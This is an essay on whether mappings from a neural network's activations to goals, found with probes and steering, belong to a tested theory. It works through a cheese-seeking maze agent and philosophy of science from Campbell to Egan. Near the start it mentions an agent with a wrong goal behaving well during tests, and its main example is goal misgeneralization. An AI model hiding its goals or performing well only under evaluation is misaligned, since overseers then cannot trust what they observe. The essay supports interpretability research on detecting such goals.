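# Are mappings from an AI system's internal states to goals part of the theory being tested?

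## What does it mean to link an internal state to a goal?

A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a particular goal, value or preference. People make such claims about one another all the time, mostly on the strength of behaviour: somebody who gets up at noon and walks towards the kitchen probably wants lunch. Researchers make them about AI systems too, and there they have a second kind of evidence, because they can record the numbers that a system computes on the way to its answer. Some of them then adopt a rule that takes one of those numbers and gives it a meaning in the vocabulary of goals. A rule of this kind is a mapping, and its standing is unclear. It might belong to the theory that an experiment tests. It might be a separate assumption, or just a convenient way of talking. ("Theory" here always means the account that researchers hold of how the system works and what it will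 do, never something that the system itself believes.)

Behaviour alone does not fully reveal an agent's goals. An agent that keeps failing at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give both as reasons to examine internal states. They also write that the field has no established method for attributing goals to AI agents, so researchers are still developing standards of evidence as they produce results.

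### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. Training fixes the weights, which are the multipliers in that arithmetic. The results, called activations, change with every input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a page by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, describes activations as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out, and adds that they "encode Claude's thoughts". Anyone with access to the network can check that the numbers are there by printing them, but the claim that they encode thoughts is already a mapping from internal states to thoughts.

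A layer with a thousand activations gives a list of a thousand numbers, which one can think of as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results reduces the activations to one number. With three activations (2, −1, 3) and the direction (1, 2, 1), the sum is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. This is the dot product a · w, where a is the list of activations and w is the direction. Researchers care about directions because language models appear to represent features this way, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that they do.

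There are two common ways to find a direction that represents a trait. The simpler is to average the activations over cases that show the trait and subtract the average over cases that do not. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports directions for flattery, making up facts and "evil", all found this way. The other is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a labelled property from the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a standard probe, a logistic regression trained on activations labelled 1 or 0. It learns the multipliers that best separate the two groups, and those multipliers serve as the direction. The two methods can give different directions because subtraction uses only the two averages, while the probe fits every example.

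A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, warns that probes can often pick out features that play no causal role in the output. Researchers therefore use steering, in which they change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether behaviour changes to match. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a clear example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to recover the state of the board from its activations, such as whether a black tile lay on square e4. When researchers switch the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network makes moves that suit a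 white tile. Successful steering is much better evidence than a probe alone, but it does not single out one direction, because according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many directions have the same effect on behaviour.

### What a goal adds

Labelling examples is easy in Othello because the experimenter can see the board. Goals can't be observed directly. Chalmers says that probes suit belief-like states, but he sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Methods that don't use labels have a similar problem. For its natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words, and it cautions that these descriptions can be wrong. Some include details that appear nowhere in the transcript, which a reader can catch by checking the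 text. Errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch because there is no text to check them against.

Mapping an internal state to a goal also requires more than mapping one to an Othello tile. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that has the causal effects, from its content, which is what the state is about. Those two are enough for a tile, but a goal also involves the system's attitude to the content. Chalmers gives the example of an earthquake. It matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that one has happened or has one as its goal, and a probe that detects the concept "earthquake" in the activations does not distinguish between them. A mapping that reads a number as a goal therefore has to specify what the goal is about and claim that the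 system is pursuing it, rather than merely representing it.

### The maze, the cheese and the number g

A hypothetical agent learns to run mazes in which its makers always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner and reward the agent for reaching it. In every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves, so the training record, however long, cannot show which of the two the agent learned. The example follows a real experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the agent ran to the empty corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Researchers still use versions of this set-up, including one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which credits the underlying idea to Hubinger.

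The researchers now run the finished agent in a few hundred mazes with the cheese somewhere else. Suppose some runs end at the cheese and others at the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports this mixture in a real agent of this type. For each run, the researchers save the activations a of one middle layer at the first step and label the run by where it ended. They then train a probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe gives a direction w, which they use to compute a number g = a · w for each run, shifted so that zero falls between the groups. They conclude that when g is positive, the agent is pursuing the cheese, not the corner.

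The labels in this procedure recorded destinations, and the researchers added the word "goal" themselves. Their claim has three parts.

The first is an account of the mechanism. The middle layer computes g from the picture of the maze at the first step, g stays roughly constant through the run, and the later layers that choose the moves take it as an input. An engineer could check all of this knowing only that the network receives a grid of pixels and outputs one of four moves.

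The second piece is the mapping, under which positive g means the agent is pursuing the cheese and negative g means it is pursuing the corner. A full statement of the mapping specifies the layer, the direction w, the cut-off and what each sign of g means. The mapping concerns the run in progress. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which he places in a network's activations, from standing ones, which he places in its weights. g belongs with the active attitudes. It can be positive in one maze and negative in the next without any change to the agent.

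The third piece is the predictions that follow from the other two pieces and the ordinary understanding that an agent pursuing something takes a route that leads to it. In mazes nobody has tried yet, an agent with positive g will reach the cheese, even if the route leads directly away from the corner.

The following prediction depends on the account of the mechanism, the mapping, and a description of what pursuing a goal looks like in a maze. The researchers put the cheese in the bottom left of a new maze and find that g is positive. At the tenth step they subtract enough of w from the activations to make g negative, and they hold it there. The agent should turn round and head for the top right corner. Without the account of the mechanism, the researchers would have no reason to expect this, because changing g might not change what the agent does, just as bending the needle on a fuel gauge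 doesn't change the amount of fuel. Without the mapping, they could expect the moves to change but could not say that the new route would lead to the corner. Without the description of pursuit, the claim that the agent now pursues the corner would not imply any particular moves.

A person with all the weights could compute the agent's next move exactly, without referring to cheese or goals. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers already have complete and exact knowledge of a network's arithmetic and still do not understand the network, so they have to posit unseen entities, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Chalmers grants that an account of the algorithm will often predict better than one in terms of goals, but he thinks it would be hard for people to follow and would miss generalisations.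 The mapping lets a researcher briefly state what the agent will do in a thousand mazes before running any of them, which is useful only if the statement is true.

### Three questions about the mapping

Three questions about the mapping are easy to confuse: whether it is part of the theory, whether it is correct, and whether anyone can test it. The maze agent shows that the answers can vary independently.

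Whether a mapping is part of a theory doesn't settle whether it is accurate or testable. Suppose g actually measures how close the cheese is to the starting square, and the agent happens to end at the cheese when it starts nearby. Then the mapping from g to pursuing the cheese is wrong, even if the researchers made it central to their theory. Suppose instead that they use "pursuing the cheese" only as a label for a graph and would readily replace it. The label is then not part of their theory, but it may still describe the agent accurately. A mapping with a fixed w and a fixed cut-off can be tested by moving the cheese and observing what the agent does. A looser version, on which positive g means that the agent favours the cheese "at bottom" whatever it does, can't be tested, and declaring it part of the theory wouldn't change that.

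Whether a mapping is part of the theory and whether it is correct are separate questions, and confusing them leads to two bad inferences. The first is that a mapping cannot be wrong if it is only an interpretation, but a mapping outside the theory can still be wrong. The second is that a successful steering experiment shows the mapping was in the theory all along. The experiment is evidence about whether the mapping is correct, but it cannot show what the researchers had committed to beforehand.

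### What depends on whether it is part of the theory

The steering prediction would fail if g went negative and the agent still went to the cheese. If the mapping is part of the theory, the theory as stated would then be wrong, and its holders would have to change some part of it. If the mapping is a separate assumption, they could drop it and keep their account of the mechanism, provided that g does feed the layers that determine the agent's moves. If the mapping is only a convenient description, the failure would count against nothing more than a choice of words, and a success would not have been evidence for it either.

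The answer also affects what the researchers have to write down before they run the test. A theory that includes the mapping is not fully stated until it specifies the layer, the direction, the cut-off and the meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal mechanisms, and a claim about g can meet that demand only if g stays fixed. A team that picks a new direction after each failure can keep fitting its results for a long time, because with a few hundred runs and several thousand activations, some direction nearly always separates the runs so far. Researchers who treat the mapping as a separate assumption must still specify it in advance, because the prediction depends on it. If they treat it as a description, they don't have to, but they then have no prediction about goals to test.

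Two teams that agree on every detail of the mechanism, including w, may still hold different theories if they read g differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation of a network as a pair, made up of a circuit (the part of the network responsible for the behaviour) and a mapping from its activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. It counts two explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying as incompatible if the pairs differ. On that definition, the teams disagree even though they share the circuit. But the paper's variables are the zeros and ones of logic gates, and extending the definition to goals takes a further step.

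Philosophers of physics have argued over the general question for decades, as part of a wider debate about the rules that link a theory's terms to observation. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, starts from an undisputed case: the English and French translations of Newton's *Principia* did not create new theories. Other cases are disputed. Some philosophers, including Hans Reichenbach, held that two theories with the same predictions are the same theory. Kevin Coffey argued in 2014 that sameness depends on interpretation, that is, on whether the two theories describe the same things under the same laws. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) requires both a formal match and a match of interpretation, because the major accounts of physical theories all include a formal part and an interpretation.

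How much this matters for the maze depends on the readings. Suppose one team reads positive g as "pursuing the cheese" and the other reads it as "pursuing the yellow object". The cheese was the only yellow thing in every maze so far, so the two teams have agreed on every run. Their predictions would differ if the next maze also had a yellow ball, so they hold different theories on any of these views. The case is harder to judge if the second team instead reads positive g as "its moves lead to the cheese" and doesn't speak of pursuit, because both teams then expect the same route in every maze that either can think of. Reichenbach's test would count these readings as one theory phrased in two ways. Coffey's would count them as two theories if the first team uses "pursuing" to mean something in the agent that the second team has left out.

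## Did philosophers of science count the linking rules as part of a theory?

Physicists working on the kinetic theory of gases faced the same problem as the maze researchers. The theory describes a gas as a large number of moving molecules. Nobody could watch a molecule move, so physicists needed rules connecting molecules to things they could measure. A standard example, given in Carnap's *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), is that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Philosophers call such statements correspondence rules, and they have long disagreed about whether correspondence rules are part of the theory or only help people use it.

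The disagreement is easiest to see when a linking rule changes. The rule for the maze could change in two ways. In a change of probe, the researchers find a better direction, perhaps in a different layer, and still read the resulting number as pursuit of the cheese. In a change of reading, they keep the direction w but read positive g as pursuit of the yellow object. Depending on the view, either change could count as a new theory, a new hypothesis, or just a new measuring instrument.

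### Campbell's dictionary

Norman Campbell, an English experimental physicist, counted the linking rules as part of a theory. According to the two encyclopedia entries in *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)*, he divided a theory into a hypothesis, which relates the theory's own "ideas" to one another, and a dictionary, which relates those ideas to measurable quantities. He illustrated this with an invented theory. Its hypothesis is that a and b are constants and that two variables, c and d, are always equal. In its dictionary, the resistance of a piece of metal is (c² + d²)a and its temperature is cd/b. Since c = d, the resistance is 2ac² and the temperature is c²/b. Dividing resistance by temperature gives 2ab, a constant, so resistance is proportional to temperature.

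Nobody could test the hypothesis alone. The dictionary also affects which law follows. If the entry for temperature were c²d/b, the same division would give 2ab/c, which varies with c, so the proportional law would no longer follow even though the hypothesis had not changed.

In the maze, the hypothesis might be that in each run the agent pursues either the cheese or the corner. The dictionary would then say that it pursues the cheese when g is positive. Campbell held that the hypothesis basically gives a theory its identity. On his account, researchers who change the probe keep the same theory and revise its dictionary. If they change the reading from "pursuing the cheese" to "pursuing the yellow object", they have a new theory, because the new idea has to go into the hypothesis.

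Campbell required a theory to have an analogy as well as a hypothesis and a dictionary, since one can always invent more hypotheses that yield the same laws. The analogy had to be with something whose laws people already know. The molecules of the kinetic theory, for example, behave like particles that one could watch bouncing in a box. He considered the analogy essential to the theory, and objected to philosophers who treated it only as an aid to inventing the theory. In the maze, the analogy would be with an animal going after food. By Campbell's standard, the goal words would therefore be more than what the philosopher Frances Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that accompanies a theory without being part of it. But he never made clear what the analogy had to consist of, which leaves open how much like an animal the agent must be.

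### Carnap's theoretical and correspondence postulates

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave the division a logical form that became known as the received view. Lutz (2024), in *The Received View and Its Images*, credits it mainly to Carnap and to the earlier work of Carl Hempel. The received view separates observational terms, such as "blue", from theoretical terms, such as "electron". The theoretical postulates, T, contain theoretical terms but no observational ones, while the correspondence postulates, C, contain both. The theory is the conjunction of T and C, which Carnap wrote as TC.

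Carnap used a thermometer as an example of a correspondence postulate in a 1959 lecture, which Psillos (2000) published in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*. The postulate describes how to build the instrument, mark its scale and put it into a liquid, and ends with an instruction to take the number on the scale as the liquid's temperature. The maze mapping likewise consists of a procedure for computing g, followed by an instruction to take its sign as the agent's goal.

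A philosopher in Carnap's day might have said that g is not observable, because nobody perceives it with the senses. Carnap noted that physicists use "observable" more broadly, for any quantity they can measure in a fairly simple and direct way. That broader use covers g but not pursuit.

To write the maze theory in Carnap's form, let r stand for a run. There are two theoretical terms: P(r) means that the agent pursues the cheese in run r, and Q(r) means that it pursues the corner. There are three observational terms: G(r) means that g is positive in run r, E(r) that the run ends at the cheese, and K(r) that it ends at the corner. Then:

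T: ∀r [(P(r) ∨ Q(r)) ∧ ¬(P(r) ∧ Q(r))]

C: ∀r [(P(r) ↔ G(r)) ∧ (P(r) → E(r)) ∧ (Q(r) → K(r))]

The symbol ∀r means "for every run r". The others mean "or" (∨), "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). T is the claim that in every run the agent pursues exactly one of the two goals. The mapping is P(r) ↔ G(r), the first part of C. The rest of C is a crude version of the ordinary understanding of pursuit, in which an agent gets to whatever it pursues. The account of the mechanism uses no goal words, so it appears in neither T nor C. Carnap would have counted that account among the empirical laws.

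Suppose that g is negative in a new maze. The mapping implies that the agent is not pursuing the cheese. T then implies that it is pursuing the corner, and the last part of C implies that the run will end there. Without the mapping, we can't infer anything about the destination from g. Carnap included correspondence rules mainly for this reason, because we can't derive a law about observable things from laws about unobservable ones without them.

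Strictly, any change to C produces a different conjunction and so a different TC, but Carnap was less strict in practice. He pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists kept adding correspondence rules as they found new ways to measure things, while the basic laws of mechanics and electromagnetism hardly changed. He contrasted this with a revolution, in which a new theory replaces the old one. So if the researchers add a second probe in another layer, they extend their theory without replacing it, provided that the two probes never disagree about a run. The physicist Percy Bridgman was stricter. He held that each way of measuring electric current defines its own concept of current, so on his account each probe would define its own concept of pursuit. A change of reading is a bigger step than adding a probe for Carnap too, because it introduces a new theoretical term.

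### The Ramsey sentence

The Cambridge logician Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its theoretical terms, by replacing each one with a variable and asserting that something satisfies the resulting statement. Carnap later came up with the same idea and presented it as his own at a conference in 1955. In a letter that Psillos prints, Carnap admits that he has since found the passage in Ramsey's book and that he had underlined it himself.

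With X in place of P and Y in place of Q, the Ramsey sentence of the maze theory is:

RTC: ∃X ∃Y ∀r [(X(r) ∨ Y(r)) ∧ ¬(X(r) ∧ Y(r)) ∧ (X(r) ↔ G(r)) ∧ (X(r) → E(r)) ∧ (Y(r) → K(r))]

The symbol ∃X means "there is a property X". The whole sentence, which no longer contains the word "pursues", means that there are two properties of runs, X and Y, such that every run has exactly one of them, a run has X if and only if g is positive in that run, runs with X end at the cheese, and runs with Y end at the corner.

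Ramsey's result was that this sentence has exactly the same observational consequences as the original theory. In the maze one can work out what they are. If the Ramsey sentence is true, a run with positive g has X and so ends at the cheese, while any other run has Y and so ends at the corner. Conversely, if every run with positive g ends at the cheese and every other run ends at the corner, then "g is positive" can serve as X and "g is not positive" as Y, which makes the Ramsey sentence true. So it is equivalent to this:

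∀r [(G(r) → E(r)) ∧ (¬G(r) → K(r))]

This claim is only about the sign of g and where runs end. A team that won't talk about pursuit, and says only that the agent's moves lead to the cheese when g is positive, already accepts this whole claim. The team that talks about pursuit adds what Carnap, following other writers, called surplus meaning. The team that prefers "the yellow object" has a different Ramsey sentence, because its version of C mentions a different destination.

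Carnap used Ramsey's device to solve a problem that Hempel had raised. A theory's postulates both give its terms meaning and have factual content, and Hempel doubted that anyone could separate the two. Carnap proposed taking the Ramsey sentence as the factual part and the conditional RTC → TC as the part that gives meaning. In the maze example, the conditional means that if any two properties fit the description, then pursuing the cheese and pursuing the corner fit it. The conditional has no observational consequences except logical truths.

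Carnap's division separates the mapping into a factual claim and a decision about meaning. The factual claim is that the sign of g sorts runs by their destination, which an experiment could refute. The researchers make a decision about meaning when they call the sorting property "pursuing the cheese". A successful prediction supports the factual claim but not the choice of words.

The mapping P(r) ↔ G(r) defines pursuit as having a positive g. Carnap advised physicists against rules like that, because a term with a full observational definition stops being theoretical and leaves no room for later discoveries. A thermometer, for example, works only over part of the temperature range, so its readings can't fully define temperature. The researchers could follow this advice by adopting a weaker rule, under which g above 1 means pursuit of the cheese, g below −1 means pursuit of the corner, and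 values in between leave the question open. They could then add a second probe to cover the unclear runs. But under a weaker rule, the claim that some suitable property exists may be very easy to satisfy. The mathematician Max Newman found this weakness in a related proposal by Bertrand Russell in 1928.

### What Hempel changed

Ernest Nagel also counted the rules as part of a theory. His book *The Structure of Science* (1961) lists three components of a theory: an abstract calculus, a set of correspondence rules, and a model that gives the calculus some familiar content, much as Campbell's analogy was meant to do.

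Hempel had relied on the received view for years before he rejected it in lectures between 1965 and 1971. In its place, he described a theory as a set of internal principles together with a set of bridge principles. The internal principles describe the theory's own entities and processes. The bridge principles connect these to vocabulary that people understood before the theory, whether or not that vocabulary is observational. Niels Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom, for example, had to account for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off. Physicists couldn't see wavelengths, but they already had the concept from earlier theories.

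Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, argues that Hempel's position had changed very little. Hempel complained that the received view seemed to treat correspondence rules as conventions about words, which stand outside the theory's own sentences. Yet his 1958 essay "The Theoretician's Dilemma", which he cited as an example of the received view, treats the rules as ordinary sentences and joins them to the rest of the theory. In it he also states explicitly that the basic vocabulary need not be observational as long as people already understand it. Carnap had shown in 1936 that several such rules taken together usually have factual consequences, so they can't all be true by convention. Lutz defends the received view, but most of his evidence comes from Hempel's own publications and is hard to dispute. Hempel counted the rules as part of the theory in 1958 and still did in 1970.

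Hempel's emphasis on vocabulary that people already understand changes the role of the mapping in the maze example. For Carnap, "pursues" is a theoretical term because nobody can observe pursuit. But people have always used the word about animals and one another, so on Hempel's version it can enter the theory with its usual meaning, and g is the new term. The mapping is still a bridge principle, since it connects the theory's own vocabulary to something else, but it can no longer define pursuit. It is a claim about something people already understood, and it could be false even if the sign of g predicted every destination. On this version, changing the probe and changing the reading are both revisions of the theory, and researchers would have to justify them with evidence, like any other revision.

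### Rules as measuring procedures

Schaffner (1969), in *Correspondence Rules*, argues that a scientific theory is already meaningful before anyone writes correspondence rules for it, and that scientists introduce the rules to explain and test things at the level of observation. He analyses one class of rules as causal sequences, which shows how theories depend on one another. In a thermometer, for example, heat makes the mercury expand, the expansion moves the top of the column, and the physics of expansion covers the steps in between.

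This fits the maze example fairly well, because everyone understood the claim that the agent is after the cheese, and could have tested it by moving the cheese, before anyone had computed g. On Schaffner's account, changing the probe would provide a new way to test the same theory, while changing the reading would alter what the theory claims, whether or not a probe is used.

Suppe, in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, reaches a similar position with a different argument. Scientists rarely apply a theory to raw events. They first turn their observations into data about an idealised system, such as the velocity a falling milk bottle would have had if it had been a point mass in a vacuum. This step draws on measurement, calibration, experimental design and often other sciences. Then they use the theory's laws to calculate what the idealised system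 will do next. Mistakes in the two steps need different corrections, but on the received view both steps belong to the correspondence rules, which are part of the theory. Suppe argues that an experimental error that produces a false prediction would therefore force scientists to change the theory. He places the step from events to data outside the theory to avoid this.

The objection works better against some errors than others. Suppose that somebody in the maze laboratory saves the activations from the second step when the rule calls for the first. The prediction fails, but the rule can stay as it is because nobody followed it. If everyone followed the rule and the cut-off was in the wrong place, the received view does count the repair as a change of theory, which seems out of proportion for moving a cut-off from 0 to 0.2. A defender of the received view could reply with Lutz's point that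 whether a sentence is a correspondence rule depends on which theory is under investigation. The rules for a thermometer come from other theories, and their role in interpretation is like that of auxiliary assumptions in testing. This reply brings the two sides quite close together, but it leaves open the general problem of whether to blame the theory or the auxiliary assumptions when a joint prediction fails.

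There are two reasons to hesitate before treating the probe as an instrument, which would let the researchers replace it without changing their theory. First, physicists trust a thermometer because they have a separate, well-tested account of why mercury expands. There is no comparable account of why a positive dot product should indicate pursuit, and the probe's labels recorded only destinations. Second, when the researchers steer the agent, they treat g as a cause of what it does, and perhaps as the pursuit itself, which is a much stronger claim than that g indicates pursuit.

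### Models and what they are models of

Suppe's account is one version of the semantic view, which Patrick Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere also developed in different forms. On this view, a theory is a family of models rather than a set of sentences. A model might be two point masses that attract each other according to Newton's law of gravitation. Scientists can then make a further hypothesis that some real system, such as the earth and the moon, resembles the model closely enough, and this hypothesis, unlike the model itself, can be true or false.

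A model for the maze would be an imaginary agent with one internal switch. The picture of the maze sets the switch at the start, and the switch's position determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. We can work out how this agent would behave, even if its switch were flipped halfway through a run, without claiming that a real network works this way. The hypothesis is that this trained network is an agent of that kind and that the sign of g is its switch. Changing the probe changes the hypothesis but not the model. Changing the reading requires a different model if the model's destinations are labelled "cheese" and "corner", but only a different hypothesis if they are labelled destination 1 and destination 2.

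The semantic view can count the linking rules as part of a theory. In *Explaining Science* (1988), Giere counted as a theory both the models and the hypotheses that link them to real systems. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen held that presenting a theory includes specifying which parts of its models are meant to represent observable phenomena. Both philosophers separate the model from the claim about the world, and whether the word "theory" covers one or both is largely a matter of usage. The separation is still useful because two laboratories that share the switch model can see that they disagree only about which number in the network is the switch.

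Michael Weisberg takes a middle position in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). He holds that a model is a structure together with the modeller's construal of it. The construal includes an assignment, which matches parts of the structure to parts of the world, and an intended scope, which is what the model is meant to cover. It also includes standards of fidelity for how closely the model's output must match what happens and how well its inner workings must match the real causes. In the maze, the assignment would match the switch to the sign of g. The scope might be this agent in mazes of up to a certain size. The researchers might accept the model if it predicts 95 out of 100 destinations correctly, and they might also require that g actually drives the moves.

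On this account, the mapping is part of the model but not of its mathematical structure. Changing the assignment gives a new model with the same structure, which fairly describes a change of probe. Weisberg's standards of fidelity are also useful, because two teams can agree on the assignment and still disagree about whether the model succeeds. One team may require only that it predict the correct destinations, while the other requires that it identify the right cause. A rule such as "positive g means pursuing the cheese" doesn't specify which standard applies.

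### Lewis and the rule that nobody has to add

Linking rules also connect one science to another. Nagel called a theory reducible when its established statements follow from those of a more basic science. As Lutz recounts, Nagel came to allow any linking sentences the derivation needs. On the usual view, these links, or bridge laws, are extra empirical hypotheses. Scientists accept them because the combined theory is simpler.

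David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that scientists may not need to add linking rules to a theory. Suppose a theory explains a machine in terms of states, each of which responds to inputs by producing outputs and leading to other states. The theory names these states, and each name refers to whatever plays the role the theory describes. If engineers later open the machine and find that one set of mechanical states, and no other, plays those roles, then the names refer to those mechanical states. Anyone who accepts the definitions and the engineers' findings is already committed to this link, so nobody has to posit it or defend it on grounds of simplicity.

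In the maze, the theory would define pursuing the cheese as the state that the picture of the maze causes at the first step, that lasts through the run, and that makes the route lead to the cheese wherever the cheese is. If the account of the mechanism shows that having a positive g does all of this, and that nothing else in the network does, then having a positive g is pursuing the cheese. The mapping then follows from the theory and the account of the mechanism together. Changing the probe would correct the claim about which state plays the role, whereas changing the reading would change the role itself and so introduce a new term, because the route would now have to lead to the yellow object.

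Much here depends on defining pursuit in terms of a role. Someone who thinks that pursuit takes more than steering a route will reject the definition, however well the researchers understand the network. It is also possible that nothing in the network plays the role, or comes close. Lewis compares such cases to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The word refers to nothing because nothing does what the theory described. Likewise, "pursuing the cheese" might refer to nothing in this agent.

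The argument also requires that only one state play the role. Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope for this, and proposed that if several things fit a theory equally well, its terms refer to none of them. Carnap allowed several things to fit. He defined theoretical terms using David Hilbert's epsilon operator, a logical device that stands for one of the things that fit without specifying which. He thought this looseness was good for science because later postulates could narrow the choice.

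The weaker rule for g does not classify runs where g is between −1 and 1. Suppose g is 0.3 in a maze with the cheese in the top right corner, as in training. The run ends at the cheese and the corner at once, so one can count it as pursuit of either and still satisfy every postulate. Carnap would keep the theory and wait for another rule to decide such runs. On Lewis's proposal, however, "pursuing the cheese" would not yet refer to anything, even in the runs where g is 5.

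Such ties may be common in neural networks. If infinitely many directions have the same effect on behaviour, as the work on steering vectors found, then steering alone cannot show that g is the only candidate. The researchers would have to define the role more narrowly, for example by requiring that the agent's later layers use the state during ordinary runs, and then check whether only one candidate is left.

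## Is calling an internal state a goal part of the explanation or a comment on it?

Campbell, Carnap and Lewis all treated the link between a theory's terms and everything else as part of the theory, or as something that follows from it. Frances Egan denies this for links that specify what an internal state is about. Researchers who explain seeing, reaching and navigating as forms of computation routinely say that a group of neurons represents an edge or a place. Egan thinks they have good reasons to say this, but that it isn't part of their explanations. If the same holds for goals, "the agent is pursuing the cheese" is only a comment on the theory of the maze agent.

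### Two mappings in an adding machine

*A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018) describes an adding machine at three levels. The lowest level is physical. Being in states p₁ and p₂ causes the machine to go into state p₃. In a pocket calculator, these states would be patterns of electric charge. The middle level is computational, and its states s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the symbols the machine works with, such as numerals. The top level consists of the numbers themselves, n, m and n + m.

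Two mappings connect the levels. The realization function, f_R, maps physical states to computational states, so f_R(p₁) = s₁. Many slightly different patterns of charge count as the same numeral, so f_R can map many physical states to one symbol. The interpretation function, f_I, maps computational states to what they stand for. If f_I(s₁) = 2 and f_I(s₂) = 3, then the machine should go into a state s₃ for which f_I(s₃) = 5. The machine computes addition if its causes and effects match sums in this way in every case.

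The states that f_R picks out are the vehicles, and Egan is a realist about them. She compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by the proteins they help produce and ignore many other chemical differences, but genes are still real. Anything with causes and effects can be a vehicle. Egan includes patterns of activation in a neural network, so g would qualify if the maze agent's network uses it.

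Egan is more cautious about what f_I assigns. *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes two kinds of content. Mathematical content consists of the numbers, vectors and so on that a mechanism computes with. Her example is a filter in early vision that the neuroscientist David Marr described. It smooths an image and computes how fast light intensity changes from point to point, a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The same mechanism would still compute this function inside an ear. Cognitive content is what people usually mean by content, such as edges or cups. It depends on where the mechanism sits and what the animal uses it for.

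### The theory proper and the gloss

Egan's "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses, the structures the algorithm works on, and the processes that change those structures. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the surroundings, above all the regular correlations between internal states and things outside. For Marr's filter, one such fact is that sharp changes in light that coincide at several scales usually mark something physical, such as the boundary of an object. This fact is needed to explain why computing a Laplacian of a Gaussian would help an animal see. Egan argues that, with the ecological component included, the theory fully explains the animal's successes and occasional failures without claiming that anything represents an edge.

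"The filter represents edges" belongs to the gloss. People began by asking how an animal sees what is where, but the theory is stated in terms of functions and correlations, so Egan uses the gloss to connect the theory to the question. She says it also helps researchers keep track of what is going on inside a complicated system. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she adds that the gloss lets researchers sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes.

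Egan keeps mathematical content in the theory because it specifies which function the mechanism computes. She puts cognitive content in the gloss, partly because the theory can do without it and partly because she thinks no objective fact determines a single cognitive content for a state. Her best-known example supporting the second reason involves a frog.

### What the frog's state is about

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. Some internal state triggers this, and philosophers have long argued about what the state represents. It could represent a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing, and in a normal pond the same object is all three. Egan points out that philosophers who hoped to settle the question by asking what the state evolved to indicate have at various times proposed all three answers.

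She thinks the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. "Fly" suits a question about how the frog fits into its environment, "food" suits one about survival, and "small dark moving thing" suits one about how the prey-catching mechanism works. The chosen reading then determines what counts as a mistake. If a pellet sets off the frog's tongue, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly on the first reading but has made no mistake on the third, even though its neurons and tongue do the same thing in both cases.

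A second example is an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact physical duplicate has states that correlate with shadows, which helps its owner to see. The two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same algorithms. A textbook author who wants to sell to both planets writes that Visua represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn about edges. For Egan, the same description of the mechanism works on both planets and only the gloss has to change. In *Explaining Representation*, a reply to a critic, she holds that in general one has to look at actual models, and what they imply for circumstances other than the normal ones, to find out whether content identifies a theory's states.

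Both examples have a weakness. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that our inability to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on the system it is part of, so whether the two Visuas are in the same kind of state is the point in dispute. These objections seem right. But Egan also limits which interpretations are acceptable. She says that interpreting a system's states as stock prices would require states that actually follow the market. The frog example supports the modest conclusion that the facts narrow the candidate interpretations to a few and may leave the researcher to choose among them.

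### Dividing up the maze agent

Egan writes about brains and models of them, and doesn't apply her distinction between theory and gloss to a maze agent's goals. If we apply it there, "g rises when the cheese is near and changes the route" would be theory, because it reports a correlation and a cause, and "the agent wants cheese" would be gloss.

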